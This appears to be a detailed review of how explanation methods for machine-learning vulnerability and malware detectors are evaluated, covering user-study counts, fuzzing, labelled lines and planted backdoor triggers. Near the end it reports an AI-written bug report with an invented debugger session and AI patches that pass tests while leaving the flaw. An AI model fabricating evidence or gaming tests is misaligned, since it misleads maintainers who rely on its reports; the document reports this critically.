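Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe how researchers could learn which automatic measures to trust. They imagine a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, where every entry records how well people performed. Patterns would show which properties of an explanation matter for which tasks. They concede that the table would be expensive to build, since every entry requires an experiment in a real application.

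### What Nadeem and colleagues counted

Nadeem and colleagues surveyed how security researchers use explanation methods. Seven of them collected peer-reviewed papers from security and machine-learning venues, most published since 2014. At least two researchers examined each paper independently, and the whole group discussed the papers at weekly meetings. They reviewed more than 300 papers and classified 75 that they considered representative of each problem area. A random sample might have given somewhat different percentages.

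In their count, 58% of the papers aimed to assist model users, for instance by helping analysts decide which alerts to look at first. Another 22.3% supported model designers. Only 14% of the papers included user studies, with a median of 8 participants.

It is unclear what the 14% is a percentage of. Nadeem and colleagues apply it to "the reviewed literature" in the takeaway that closes their discussion of user studies. In the introduction, they give it straight after the 58%, as a share of "the cases", and call it alarming because these methods aim to work directly with model users, which suggests they mean only the papers on user assistance. The table that classifies the 75 papers has no column for user studies, and the appendices cover only the venues searched and the researchers' own experiments.

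The arithmetic doesn't establish whether the 14% is a share of all 75 papers or only of those on user assistance. If the base is all 75, 14% comes to 10.5, which is not a whole number. The table seems to list 49 papers under user assistance, and 7 out of 49 is 14.3%, which might favour the narrower reading. However, 49 out of 75 is 65%, so the table does not reproduce the 58% either.

On the wider reading, there were ten or eleven user studies. If all of them tested tools for model users, about a fifth of those tools had a user study, which is similar to the rate in AI research generally. On the narrower reading, there were about seven studies, or one for every seven tools. Either way, most of the researchers who built explanations for security staff did not report testing them on anyone.

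### What takes the place of a user study

Nadeem and colleagues think cost is a large part of why researchers measure faithfulness and speed instead of testing explanations on analysts. A program can measure both, whereas analysts' time is expensive. But faithfulness and robustness don't guarantee that an explanation is usable, and an analyst is unlikely to use one that makes no sense to them, even if it is correct.

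One tool for malware analysts displays the individual paths through a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The analyst sees parts of the model itself, so there is little doubt that the explanation is faithful. Yet Nadeem and colleagues argue that exploring about 100 trees at once does not make the model any easier to understand. Even a simple tool that plots errors and lists the top anomalies can take analysts a full day to get used to.

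Readers can also misinterpret a correct explanation. In the botnet experiment, LIME gave every feature a very low weight for almost all of the connections. According to Nadeem and colleagues, this meant that LIME's confidence in the prediction was low, given the nearby examples. A reader might instead conclude that the features hardly matter and that similar connections would get the same label. An analyst would need to know how LIME works to avoid this mistake, and only a test with analysts would show how many make it.

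Instead of running user studies, some researchers inspect a few explanations themselves and discuss them in the paper. Nadeem and colleagues cite five examples, including an earlier paper by Nadeem. They argue that a tool's developers usually know more about machine learning than its intended users and less about the users' work, so an explanation that is clear to the developers may not be clear to anyone else. They add that developers can show only the cases where the explanation worked. A few selected successes are weak evidence of how good the explanations will be in an analyst's everyday work.

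Another 17 papers did not specify who the explanations were for. Nadeem and colleagues observe that these papers seem to concentrate on faithfulness. This may be because researchers can't recruit participants for a study without deciding who the users are. The omission matters because even tools that produce the same kind of output can serve different users. Nadeem and colleagues compare two systems that highlight vulnerable code. One shows model users why the model flagged a snippet as vulnerable, while the other lets model designers check that the model relies on the right code.

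Six more papers, including the one that introduced LEMNA, treated the user and the designer as the same person. In industry they are often different people who work in different departments or even different organisations. If the designer tries an explanation and finds it helpful, that is weak evidence that an analyst at another company will find it helpful too.

Nadeem and colleagues recommend the metrics of Warnecke and colleagues and those of Ganz and colleagues as "excellent starting points" for checking whether an explanation method works. Later they cite the same two papers as examples of criteria that rarely take usability into account. These positions are compatible. Before any analyst sees the results, a designer should check whether the method shows what the model relied on, but a method that passes this check may still be unusable.

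The objection is a little harsh on Warnecke and colleagues, who included sparsity and speed because analysts have limited time and attention. No experiment is needed to show that a short list of marked instructions is easier to read than a list of thousands. But IG and LRP had almost the same average sparsity, and it is unclear whether an analyst would notice the difference. Nadeem and colleagues do not rule out using automatic measures to save expert time, provided that the measures take account of how people think.

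### How often researchers test explanations on people

The neglect of user studies extends well beyond security, but the published figures range from under 1% to more than 20%.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 22% reported a user study in their main text. Only 23% of those studies involved experts in the field, so about one paper in twenty tested its method on experts. A third of the papers offered only examples that looked reasonable. This practice became less common over the period and numerical evaluation became slightly more common, but the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%.

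Suh and colleagues searched much more widely. With a professional librarian's help, they found 18,254 papers and preprints on explainable AI in Scopus, a large database of research publications. They then searched the titles and abstracts for signs of human testing, which left 253 papers to read. Of these, 16 were off topic, 109 included no test with people, and 128 included one. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the original 18,254, which is the basis for their title.

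That figure is better read as a minimum, because the reviewers didn't read the other 18,001 papers. To reach the reading stage, a paper had to have a word such as "human" or "user" almost directly before one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview" in its title or abstract. "Study" was not on the list, so a paper whose abstract mentioned "a user study with 20 analysts" but used none of the listed phrases would have been excluded, as would any paper that described its participants only in the main text. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) allowed for this problem by keeping papers that never explicitly mentioned a user study if the reported results suggested that one had taken place.

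If the search missed a test with people in just 5% of the unread papers, counting those 900 papers would raise the total from 0.7% to 5.6%. Suh and colleagues are right that even a tenfold error would leave the rate at only 7%, but the rate that Nauta and colleagues found by reading the papers is about thirty times higher than 0.7%.

The two groups also used different denominators. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced or proposed a method, where readers can reasonably expect an evaluation. The Scopus search included any paper that mentioned explainable or transparent AI in its title or abstract, apart from reviews and a few other types. Many of those papers may apply an existing method or discuss policy, which would leave them with nothing new to test.

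The most recent broad count, in *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers published in 2023–2024 at three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). Of these papers, 11% claimed to include a user study and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The user-study rate was between 9% and 11% at each conference. It was higher at two more specialised conferences in 2025, with 19% at CVPR (computer vision) and 20% at ACL (language processing).

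| Count | Papers | How the researchers looked | Share with a user study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadeem and colleagues | 75 in security | Examined selected papers | 14% (base unclear) |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduce a method | Read the main text | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 on explainable AI | Searched titles and abstracts, then read 253 papers | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 at three machine-learning conferences | Questioned a language model about each paper | 11% |

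The fall from 22% to 11% does not establish a trend. Moshkovitz and colleagues covered fewer conferences than Nauta and colleagues and included papers that introduced no method. About 19% of their papers were primarily about mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, which researchers often pursue for scientific reasons with no particular user in mind. The language model they used to read the papers may also have made errors. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%, but the model answered 20 different questions, so a sample that small would include only about one answer on user studies. Neither they nor Nauta and colleagues covered the conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

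Roughly a tenth to a fifth of explainability papers at the main AI conferences involve a user study. The 0.7% figure shouldn't be used as an estimate of that share.

Practitioners don't seem to run many user studies either. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Only 11.8% had run a user study, and 23.5% had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The most common check was comparing explanations with expert knowledge, which 44.1% did. The same share said they had trouble explaining the results to end users, a problem that a user study could have revealed early.

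*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reviews 87 studies of AI systems that help security analysts cope with alerts. Only 9 used real alert data from a security operations centre or reported on a system in operation, while 65 relied on public benchmarks and 13 on simulations or other limited evidence. These are the closest recent figures for security, but they measure how realistic the tests were, and a system can run on real alerts without anyone checking whether analysts understand its explanations. Still, if researchers rarely test on real alerts, they probably test explanations on working analysts even less often.

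### The quality of the studies that exist

A count of user studies gives a careful experiment and a casual question to a colleague the same weight. Among the 128 papers in which Suh and colleagues found human testing, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some of the others relied on two or three experts. Many recruited college students, even when the intended users were doctors, pilots or security staff. Some researchers just asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether an explanation was explainable, or had them compare the new method with an obviously worse one that contained grammatical errors.

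Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, analysed 220 user studies from 2012 to 2022. Most gave no reason for their sample size, and most drew conclusions about people beyond the group they had studied. Among the quantitative studies, Peters and Carman found no evidence that the ones with broader conclusions had larger samples.

The median of 8 participants in security looks especially small. Suppose eight analysts each work through some alerts with explanations and some without, and the researcher counts how many do better with them. If explanations made no difference, each analyst would be as likely to do better as worse, and at least seven of the eight would still change in the same direction in 18 out of 256 cases, or 7%. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so all eight would have to improve for the result to count as significant.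 If explanations really help three analysts out of four, the chance that all eight improve is $0.75^8$, or about 10%, so the study would miss a real benefit nine times out of ten. A test that also used the size of each improvement could detect the benefit more often. Eight participants are often enough to discover that a display is confusing, but too few for fine comparisons between explanation methods.

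Some researchers object to user studies because of problems that a larger sample would not fix. The arguments that Nauta and colleagues collect include the concern that participants may favour simple explanations that match their expectations. They also include the difficulty of replicating or comparing results, and the risk that a study early in the design process can lead researchers to abandon a promising idea. Suh and colleagues reply that researchers rely on standard datasets to measure a model's accuracy, even though these also contain human biases and may not match the intended use.

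That reply is only partly convincing, because the flaw remains even if other methods share it. The worry about expectations is serious for studies that ask people which explanation they prefer. It matters less when the researcher measures performance, because an analyst's judgment of an alert is right or wrong even if the analyst likes a familiar-looking explanation. However, the researcher can score that judgment only by knowing whether the alert was a real attack.

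## The case for checking explanations against known facts

Researchers can use known facts to score the explanation itself, as well as an analyst's verdict. A researcher who knows which line of a program causes a flaw can check whether the explanation marks that line, without further output from the detector or anyone's opinion.

Such facts are scarce, because someone has to establish them separately for each flaw. In *Hunting for Truth*, Ganz and colleagues obtain them automatically by running the program until it crashes.

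### Suitability and veracity

Ganz and colleagues say that intrinsic metrics measure an explanation's suitability, meaning its potential to be interpretable in practice. An explanation may be suitable, for instance, because it is short and removing the code it marks changes the detector's output. A suitable explanation can still mark code unrelated to the flaw.

Checking veracity, or whether the marked lines match the real flaw, requires outside facts. Ganz and colleagues compare veracity to soundness in static analysis, which examines code without running it. An analysis tool is sound if what it reports about a program is true. They consider veracity arguably more important than suitability for finding software flaws.

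That seems right for a model user who has to find and repair the flaw, though not for a designer looking for artefacts.

### From highlighted lines to crashes

The method relies on fuzzing. A fuzzer is a program that generates large numbers of inputs to make another program crash. The procedure has four steps:

1. A detector flags a function as vulnerable, and an explanation method gives each part of the function a relevance score. The researchers convert these into scores for lines of code. In a graph of the code, a single node can span many lines, so they divide each node's relevance by the number of lines it spans.
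2. They keep the ten lines with the highest relevance.
3. They give these lines as targets to AFLGo, a directed fuzzer. It calculates how far each input's execution stays from the targets. At first it explores widely, then it concentrates more and more on inputs that get close.
4. They replay each crash in a debugger with a breakpoint on every highlighted line, which records whether the line ran before the crash.

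The researchers call the crash location "local ground truth" because it is a fact about one statement, not the whole program. They derive three measures from it.

The first measure is the number of distinct crashes divided by the number of distinct execution paths. A plain count of crashes would favour scattered targets, because with them the fuzzer covers more code and hits more unrelated faults.

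The second measure is how many of the highlighted lines run when the debugger replays the crash. Its weakness is that a line at the top of a function runs every time, whether or not it matters. The third measure, how far the highlighted lines are from the crash, makes up for this. Ganz and colleagues define this distance as the number of statements executed in between, although they report it in seconds. They reason that a practitioner needs less time to connect a nearby line to the crash. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

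### One flaw, several right answers

The Libxml2 flaw CVE-2016-1834 shows how the fuzzer's result can differ from an intrinsic metric's. The function that counts a string's characters overflows and returns a negative length, so the program reserves too little memory for the later copy.

The table lists the relevant lines and the methods that marked them. GradCAM combines a network's internal activations with their gradients. LineVul is a detector with built-in line-level explanations. Here, GradCAM and the other two methods explain ReVeal, one of the graph networks from the earlier comparison.

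| Line | What the code does | Marked by |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Adds one to the counter, which overflows | SmoothGrad |
| 8 | Returns the length | SmoothGrad |
| 14 | Checks whether there is any text to add | LineVul |
| 23 | Stores the bad length | GradCAM, LineVul |
| 24–25 | Stops if the length is negative (added later as the fix) | |
| 26 | Reserves the memory | GNNExplainer |
| 31 | Copies the text and crashes | LineVul |
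| 32 | Marks the end of the string | GradCAM |

When Ganz and colleagues removed lines 6 and 8, which SmoothGrad had highlighted, ReVeal no longer flagged the code, so SmoothGrad scores well on descriptive accuracy. GNNExplainer scores poorly because removing the line it highlighted, line 26, did not stop ReVeal from flagging the code. The researchers argue that ranking the methods by the fuzzer's results would put GNNExplainer first, because line 26 runs shortly before the crash. GradCAM would lose credit for highlighting line 32, which comes after the crash and never runs.

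But the overflow starts on line 6. Someone trying to understand the flaw may learn more from that line than from line 26, yet line 26 scores better on the distance measure because it is closer to the crash. An explanation can therefore score well by identifying where the damage appears, even if the damage begins elsewhere in the code.

The fix doesn't determine which lines an explanation should mark either. The maintainers added a check at lines 24 and 25, but they could instead have changed line 1 so that the counting function returned a different type of number, as Ganz and colleagues point out. An explanation could reasonably mark the overflow, the missing check or the crash, and a ground truth that accepts only one of them will count the others as errors.

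### What the fuzzing experiment found

Ganz and colleagues tested four explanation methods on two graph-based detectors, Devign and ReVeal, which classified about 70% and 78% of their test samples correctly. They also tested LineVul and VulDeeLocator, two detectors with built-in explanations. The test programs were Libxml2 (65 vulnerable versions), the Flash utility Libming (69) and the image library Giflib (8). None of their code was in the training data. Each fuzzing run lasted an hour, and the researchers repeated the experiments five times.

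As a control, they highlighted random lines. This was a demanding control, because they drew the lines only from functions known to contain bugs.

The crash rate typically rose quickly and then levelled off, so they fitted it to a curve,

$$f(t) = a \cdot \log(t) + b,$$

where $t$ is time and a larger $a$ means that the rate of crashes per path rose faster. The first column of results below is the average of the values of $a$ that they published for each program and detector.

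| Source of the highlighted lines | Rise in crashes per path, $a$ (higher is better) | Highlighted lines executed (higher is better) | Distance to the crash in seconds (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 1.07 | 15.48% | 0.084 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.05 | 11.06% | 0.077 |
| LineVul | 1.04 | 9.97% | 0.084 |
| GradCAM | 1.03 | 9.26% | 0.097 |
| VulDeeLocator | 1.02 | 10.54% | 0.094 |
| PGExplainer | 0.98 | 10.04% | 0.088 |
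| Random lines | 0.84 | 8.21% | 0.124 |

GNNExplainer did best on two of the three measures. An engineer who chose by sparsity would have rejected it, because it gave only about 75% of the code lines a relevance below one half, while PGExplainer gave 95% or more a relevance that low. By contrast, GradCAM had some of the best descriptive accuracy on ReVeal, but fewer of the lines it marked as relevant ran before the crash than with any other real method.

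SmoothGrad doesn't fit this pattern. It also had some of the best descriptive accuracy on ReVeal and was among the sparsest methods, but the lines it located were the closest to the crashes. Ganz and colleagues write that these lines were unrelated to the flaws, but their own figures don't support this. The experiment shows that intrinsic metrics can pick the wrong method, but it doesn't show that they always do.

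The margins are also small. If the percentages are shares of the ten highlighted lines, GNNExplainer marked about 1.5 lines that ran before the crash, while random selection marked 0.8. An analyst using the best method would still have to read eight or nine lines that played no part in the crash.

The explanation methods differed little in crashes per path, and random lines sometimes did better. For Libxml2, random lines had a slope of 0.25, compared with 0.23 for PGExplainer on Devign and 0.21 for GNNExplainer on ReVeal, the combination that ranks first in the worked example. On Giflib, an ordinary fuzzer with no targets reached 0.71, ahead of GradCAM and PGExplainer on Devign.

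The advantage looks much larger in a doctoral thesis that includes this work, *Software Defect Localization Using Explainable Deep Learning* (Ganz, 2023). Ganz reports values of about 2 for the four separate methods and about 1 for LineVul and VulDeeLocator, and concludes that the built-in explanations do far worse. However, the values near 2 match the sums of the Devign and ReVeal results, not their averages, and three of the four seem to be labeled with the wrong method. With averages, the difference almost disappears.

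The highlighted lines appeared to guide the fuzzer towards known flaws. With targets from SmoothGrad on Devign, it reproduced all seven timed vulnerabilities faster than the ordinary fuzzer did. For one flaw in Libxml2, the time fell from 13 minutes 12 seconds to 2 minutes 41 seconds. A flaw in Libming took three and a half hours with targets, while the ordinary fuzzer had not found it after 24 hours. But the ordinary fuzzer also wasn't given the function that the detector had flagged, so some or all of the speedup may have come from the flag rather than the highlighted lines.

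Ganz and colleagues conclude that graph-specific methods locate flaws best when explaining graph-based detectors. They present this as contradicting the 2021 study, which found little difference in descriptive accuracy between these methods and random highlighting. But Ganz and colleagues had already concluded in 2021 that graph-specific explanations relate better to the meaning of the code. The fuzzing results therefore conflict more with the earlier descriptive-accuracy results than with the earlier recommendation.

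### Flaws that do not crash

Fuzzing can only check flaws that it can trigger. The fuzzer may not reach the vulnerable code in the time available, and some flaws never cause a crash. The researchers compiled their test programs with extra memory checks, which turn some otherwise silent errors into crashes, but these checks don't catch mistakes that involve no memory error.

Ganz and colleagues list the kinds of weakness that learning-based detectors and fuzzers have found in earlier studies. Many are listed for both, including reads and writes outside a buffer. Twelve are listed only for the detectors, among them improper authorization and command injection, where an attacker makes a program run commands of their choice. A program with improper authorization may show one customer another customer's records while still running normally.

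A crash may also come from a harmless defect near the suspected flaw. Ganz and colleagues expect this to be rare and argue that a defect so close to a potential vulnerability deserves investigation anyway. For small programs with few known bugs, or when time is short, they recommend examining samples by hand instead of using intrinsic metrics.

They object to relying on people mainly for practical reasons. Their review of earlier work notes that researchers had either used intrinsic metrics or suggested expert studies to validate usefulness. The thesis accepts that a human expert could judge each explanation but calls this "too costly". The fuzzer can replace an expert who checks whether the lines relate to a crash, but it does not measure how well an analyst works with those lines.

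### Checking against labelled lines

Researchers don't need a crash if they use a dataset with the flawed lines already labelled. *Beyond Fidelity* does this for ten explanation methods and seven detectors. It uses two collections of C and C++ code: SARD, a reference collection of test programs, and a set of real vulnerabilities published between 2002 and 2019.

The score is the share of the labelled code that the explanation covers:

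$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|s^e \cap s^v|}{|s^v|}$$

Here $s^e$ is the set of code elements that the explanation selects, and $s^v$ is the set of those in the labelled lines. The study calculates separate scores for the lines that trigger the flaw and the lines that the fix changes. It can measure both for SARD, but the real vulnerabilities have labels only for the fixes.

For GNNExplainer on the detector IVDetect, fidelity on SARD ranged from 74% to 92%, while coverage of the triggering lines ranged from 7% to 64%. Coverage of the fixed lines ranged from 18% to 66%. Fidelity here measures how much masking the selected code changes the detector's score, much like descriptive accuracy.

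Some of the low coverage is unavoidable, because an explanation that selects one element can cover at most a fifth of a flaw with five labelled elements. *Beyond Fidelity* therefore also calculates the coverage that a perfect selection of the same size would achieve. Nearly all the methods were far below it. Among the five graph-based methods, only GradCAM usually found more of the triggering lines than random selection did.

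For example, a function that prints warnings in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, subtracted `cut` from a length when it should have subtracted `cut + 1`. ReVeal correctly flagged the function, but none of the five graph-based explanation methods marked the line with the mistake.

The detector may be at fault. The researchers made 100 random alterations to each correctly flagged sample. Depending on the detector, between 43% and 90% of the alterations that changed its verdict touched neither the triggering lines nor the lines changed by the fix. Random alterations often miss a few particular lines anyway, so these percentages probably overstate the problem.

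In a second, more convincing test, the researchers took 100 vulnerable samples from each of six groups in SARD and repaired them in new ways, using only words and symbols that already occurred in the dataset. The detectors had correctly classified 74% to 98% of the original repairs as safe, but did so for only 10% to 32% of the new ones. They had apparently learned what the usual repair looks like without learning what makes the code dangerous. A faithful explanation of such a detector would not necessarily mark the flaw.

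Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, use labelled lines to judge the detectors themselves. Their score, Detection Alignment, compares the relevance $r_l$ of each line, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with a label $g_l$ that is 1 for a flawed line and 0 for any other:

$$\mathrm{DA} = \frac{\sum_l \min(r_l, g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l, g_l)}$$

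An explanation gets a perfect score of 1 if it gives all its relevance to the flawed lines. Confusingly, other researchers use the same abbreviation, DA, for descriptive accuracy. Pintore and colleagues tested three detectors built on language models for code, training each on three datasets. One detector reached 0.93 on the F1 score, which combines how many flaws a detector finds with how often its warnings are right. Its alignment was only 0.08 to 0.12, depending on how the researchers calculated relevance.

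In one sample, the labelled flaw was a call to `strcpy`, which copies text without checking whether it fits. The detector gave more relevance to other lines, including a call to `memcpy`, another copying function. Of the 10,018 vulnerable functions in the detector's training data, 766 contained `memcpy` and 36 contained `strcpy`, so the detector may have learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerabilities.

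The alignment for this sample was 0.3538/8.3921, or 0.04. The numerator is the relevance of the flawed line, and the denominator is 1 for that line plus the relevance of all the others. Even if the flawed line had received the maximum relevance of 1, the score would have been only 1/8.3921, or 0.12. An explanation can therefore rank the flawed line first and still have an alignment of about 0.1 if it spreads some relevance over the rest of the function. Pintore and colleagues do not report a score for random relevance, a baseline that would have made their low figures easier to interpret.

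Their detectors also read at most 510 tokens (small pieces of code) per function. The researchers had to cut off 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions at that length, which may have removed the flawed line from some of them.

The labels can be wrong. *Beyond Fidelity* cites an investigation that found errors in 20% to 71% of the vulnerability labels in real-world datasets. Datasets often take their labels from patches, which may include unrelated changes. In the Libxml2 example, the patch only adds two lines, so the vulnerable version contains no altered line to label.

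### Planting the cause

When an explanation misses a labelled flaw, the detector may be faulty or the explanation may be unfaithful, and neither coverage nor Detection Alignment shows which. Pintore and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest first using other tests to choose a trustworthy explanation method.

Researchers can separate the two faults by deciding in advance what the model will rely on. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, did this with image classifiers. They stamped a backdoor trigger, a small pattern such as a square, on some of the training images and gave those images a false label. The classifier then worked normally on ordinary images but assigned the false label whenever the trigger appeared. Since the trigger changes the output, a good explanation of the false label should mark the trigger.

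The researchers trained 36 such classifiers and tested seven explanation methods, including LIME and GradCAM. They drew a box around the area that each explanation highlighted and measured its overlap with the trigger. Then they replaced the pixels in the box with those of the original image and checked whether the correct label returned. Using the original pixels avoided feeding the classifier strange, partly blank images.

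In one example, a yellow square made the classifier label a picture of a harvester as a tench, a kind of fish, but the explanation highlighted the hay. Only one of the seven methods could uncover the whole trigger region.

LIME and GradCAM both did much worse with a larger trigger. For one type of network, replacing the area that LIME highlighted restored the correct label in 98% of images when the trigger was a 20-by-20-pixel square in the corner, but in 60% when the square was 60 by 60 pixels. For GradCAM, the figures were 63% and 24%.

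The 98% is hard to interpret because LIME's box had an overlap of only 0.56 with the square. The box may have been too large, or removing part of the square may have been enough to disable the trigger. If the network needs only part of the square, a faithful explanation may mark only that part and get a lower overlap score.

A planted trigger provides a known fact about the model, so this test measures faithfulness, not veracity. It has the same advantage as the hand-built networks of Lee and colleagues, but it uses networks of realistic size. It also has a similar drawback, because a method that finds a yellow square in a photograph may still fail to show why a detector flagged a piece of code, where the evidence can be spread over several functions.

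### Crashing inputs and patches in 2026

AI systems that search for software flaws now produce some of this outside evidence themselves. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes earlier experiments that produced too many false alarms for wider use. The later system, built on Mozilla's existing fuzzing tools, lets a language model write and run test cases, so it can check a suspected flaw and drop it if the tests don't trigger it.

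Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took a similar approach when it reported flaws in the Firefox browser. Its researchers reproduced the first bug in a separate virtual machine, then sent Mozilla a description and a proposed patch, written by Claude, to help find the root cause. By the time they submitted it, Claude had found fifty more inputs that caused distinct crashes. Anthropic eventually scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports, though it was not sure that every crash had security implications.

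According to the trade publication SC Media, Mozilla said that small test cases, detailed demonstrations and candidate patches helped its maintainers trust the results. The maintainers could run the test cases themselves, so they didn't need to know why the model flagged a piece of code.

The experience of curl's maintainers shows why it matters that someone can repeat a reported crash. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an early AI-written report that named a nonexistent function and included an invented debugger session for a crash that never happened. Running the code showed that the report was false, though it looked like evidence. The curl project stopped paying rewards for bug reports in early 2026. By October, Stenberg rated the reports as high in quality, but they rarely contained fixes, and each one still took hours to days to assess. They were often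 correct about a bug but wrong about whether it was a security problem.

Others also describe assessment as the bottleneck. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that finding possible flaws is no longer difficult and that the work is now in deciding which are real. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

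A crashing input is better evidence that a defect exists than any set of highlighted lines. But it does not identify the cause, as the distance between lines 6 and 31 in Libxml2 shows. A patch might seem to identify it, because whoever writes the patch has to choose where to change the code.

In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet describe how in 2026 they asked two leading models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to repair six serious and complex vulnerabilities under varying conditions. Few of the patches closed every known way to exploit the flaw without changing how the program otherwise behaved. Some added a check that satisfied the tests but left the root cause in place. A patch that stops a crash blocks the input that caused it, but the patch's location is weak evidence of where the flaw began.

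Highlighted lines could still help a maintainer trace a crash back to its cause, or judge a flaw that produces no crash, such as a missing permission check. To do so, they would need to show how the flaw arises. Even a faithful explanation can't show this if the detector has learned only what repairs usually look like. A model designer can use the lines to learn what the detector relied on, which a crashing input doesn't reveal. If an explanation marks `memcpy` in function after function, it can alert the designer that the detector may rely too much on that call, even when every flagged function crashes.

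## Whether a good score shows that an explanation is true

An explanation that marks `memcpy` in function after function can correctly describe what the detector relies on and still be wrong about the code. Such an explanation is faithful but lacks veracity. A good score for descriptive accuracy or sparsity might be evidence of faithfulness, veracity, both or neither, and a good way to start finding out which is to examine a detector small enough to work through by hand.

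### A detector that reads 20 tokens

Suppose a detector reads 20-token functions. It scores a function 0.9 for "vulnerable" if the function contains a stray formatting token and 0.1 otherwise, perhaps because most of the vulnerable functions in its training data came from one project with untidy formatting. Someone runs it on a function that contains the formatting token and a copying call that writes past the end of its buffer.

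An explanation that marks only the formatting token does about as well as possible on both metrics. Removing the token lowers the detector's score from 0.9 to 0.1, its minimum. One token has a relevance of 1 and the other 19 have 0, so the average relevance is 0.05 and the sparsity is 0.95. The explanation is also faithful, but it contains nothing about the flaw, and a programmer who relied on it would change the formatting instead of fixing the flaw.

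The detector could instead give 0.9 if it finds either the copying call or the wrong length that the code passes to it, and 0.1 if it finds neither. An explanation that marks only the call would then be correct about the code and correct, though incomplete, about the detector. But removing the call would not change the score, because the length alone would keep it at 0.9.

| What the detector relies on | What the explanation marks | Score after removal (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Faithful? | Matches the flaw? |
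|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting token | Formatting token | 0.1 | 0.95 | Yes | No |
| Formatting token | Copying call | 0.9 | 0.95 | No | Yes |
| Call or length | Copying call | 0.9 | 0.95 | Partly | Yes |
| Call or length | Call and length | 0.1 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| Call or length | A semicolon | 0.9 | 0.95 | No | No |

For the detector that accepts either token, marking the copying call gets the same scores as marking a semicolon. Such cases are probably common. Ganz and colleagues note that a model that generalises well may be robust to losing its top features, which results in poor descriptive accuracy.

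Sparsity is even less informative about truth. All 20 explanations that mark a single token get 0.95, whichever token they mark. Removing the length from the explanation that marks both tokens raises its sparsity from 0.90 to 0.95, even though the explanation becomes worse.

Reversing the removal test helps with the incomplete explanation. If a researcher keeps the marked token and blanks the other 19, the detector still gives 0.9 for the copying call but only 0.1 for the semicolon. Shreekumar and colleagues include a similar experiment in their fidelity score. However, a function with 19 blanks is unlike anything in the detector's training data, so the output may not mean much.

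### The model as judge of its own explanation

Ganz and colleagues object to descriptive accuracy because it uses the model twice, first to produce the relevant lines and then to assess them. They imagine a classifier that has learned to tell boats from cars by checking whether the picture contains water. An explanation of the "boat" label marks the water and the coastline. Removing them makes the classifier perform much worse, so the explanation scores well, even though water is not what makes something a boat.

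This objection is right about veracity, because a test that uses only the model can't reveal that the model has learned the wrong thing. The objection is much weaker against faithfulness, since researchers have to run the model to find out what it relied on. The water explanation deserves its good score as a description of the classifier, but that score isn't evidence that the explanation shows how to recognise a boat.

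Ganz and colleagues think the problem gets worse when developers train a detector and its explanations together. The built-in explanations scored up to 400% better on descriptive accuracy than the separate methods, but the lines LineVul marked were no closer to the crashes than GNNExplainer's. They suspect that the close coupling makes the explanations more sensitive to artefacts. But the built-in explanations may just be more faithful to detectors that learned artefacts, in which case the higher score is correct.

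### Inputs unlike anything in training

Removing tokens can also mislead someone who only wants to know whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Suppose the output of the detector that relies on the formatting token also drops to 0.1 whenever its input contains a blank, because no function in its training data contained one. Removing any token then gives 0.1, so an explanation that marks a semicolon scores as well as the correct one.

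Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified 76.68% of ordinary test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still contained most of the information needed, so the original network must have failed largely because the damaged images were unlike those it was trained on.

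Their fix, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), takes every training and test image, removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest, and trains a new network on the altered training images. If accuracy still falls, unfamiliar images can't be the reason. They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

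On three large collections of photographs, gradients, IG and Guided Backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network) did worse than random rankings at every level of removal from 10% to 90%. The same methods had appeared to work in tests without retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine explanations of 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better than random.

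This seems to count against IG, which Warnecke and colleagues recommend for security based on tests that remove features without retraining, but the objection doesn't apply equally to all their detectors. Setting a permission to zero in Drebin+ describes an app that doesn't request it, and the training data contains many such apps. A vector of zeros in the middle of a line of C code is much stranger, so the VulDeePecker results are more doubtful than the Drebin+ ones.

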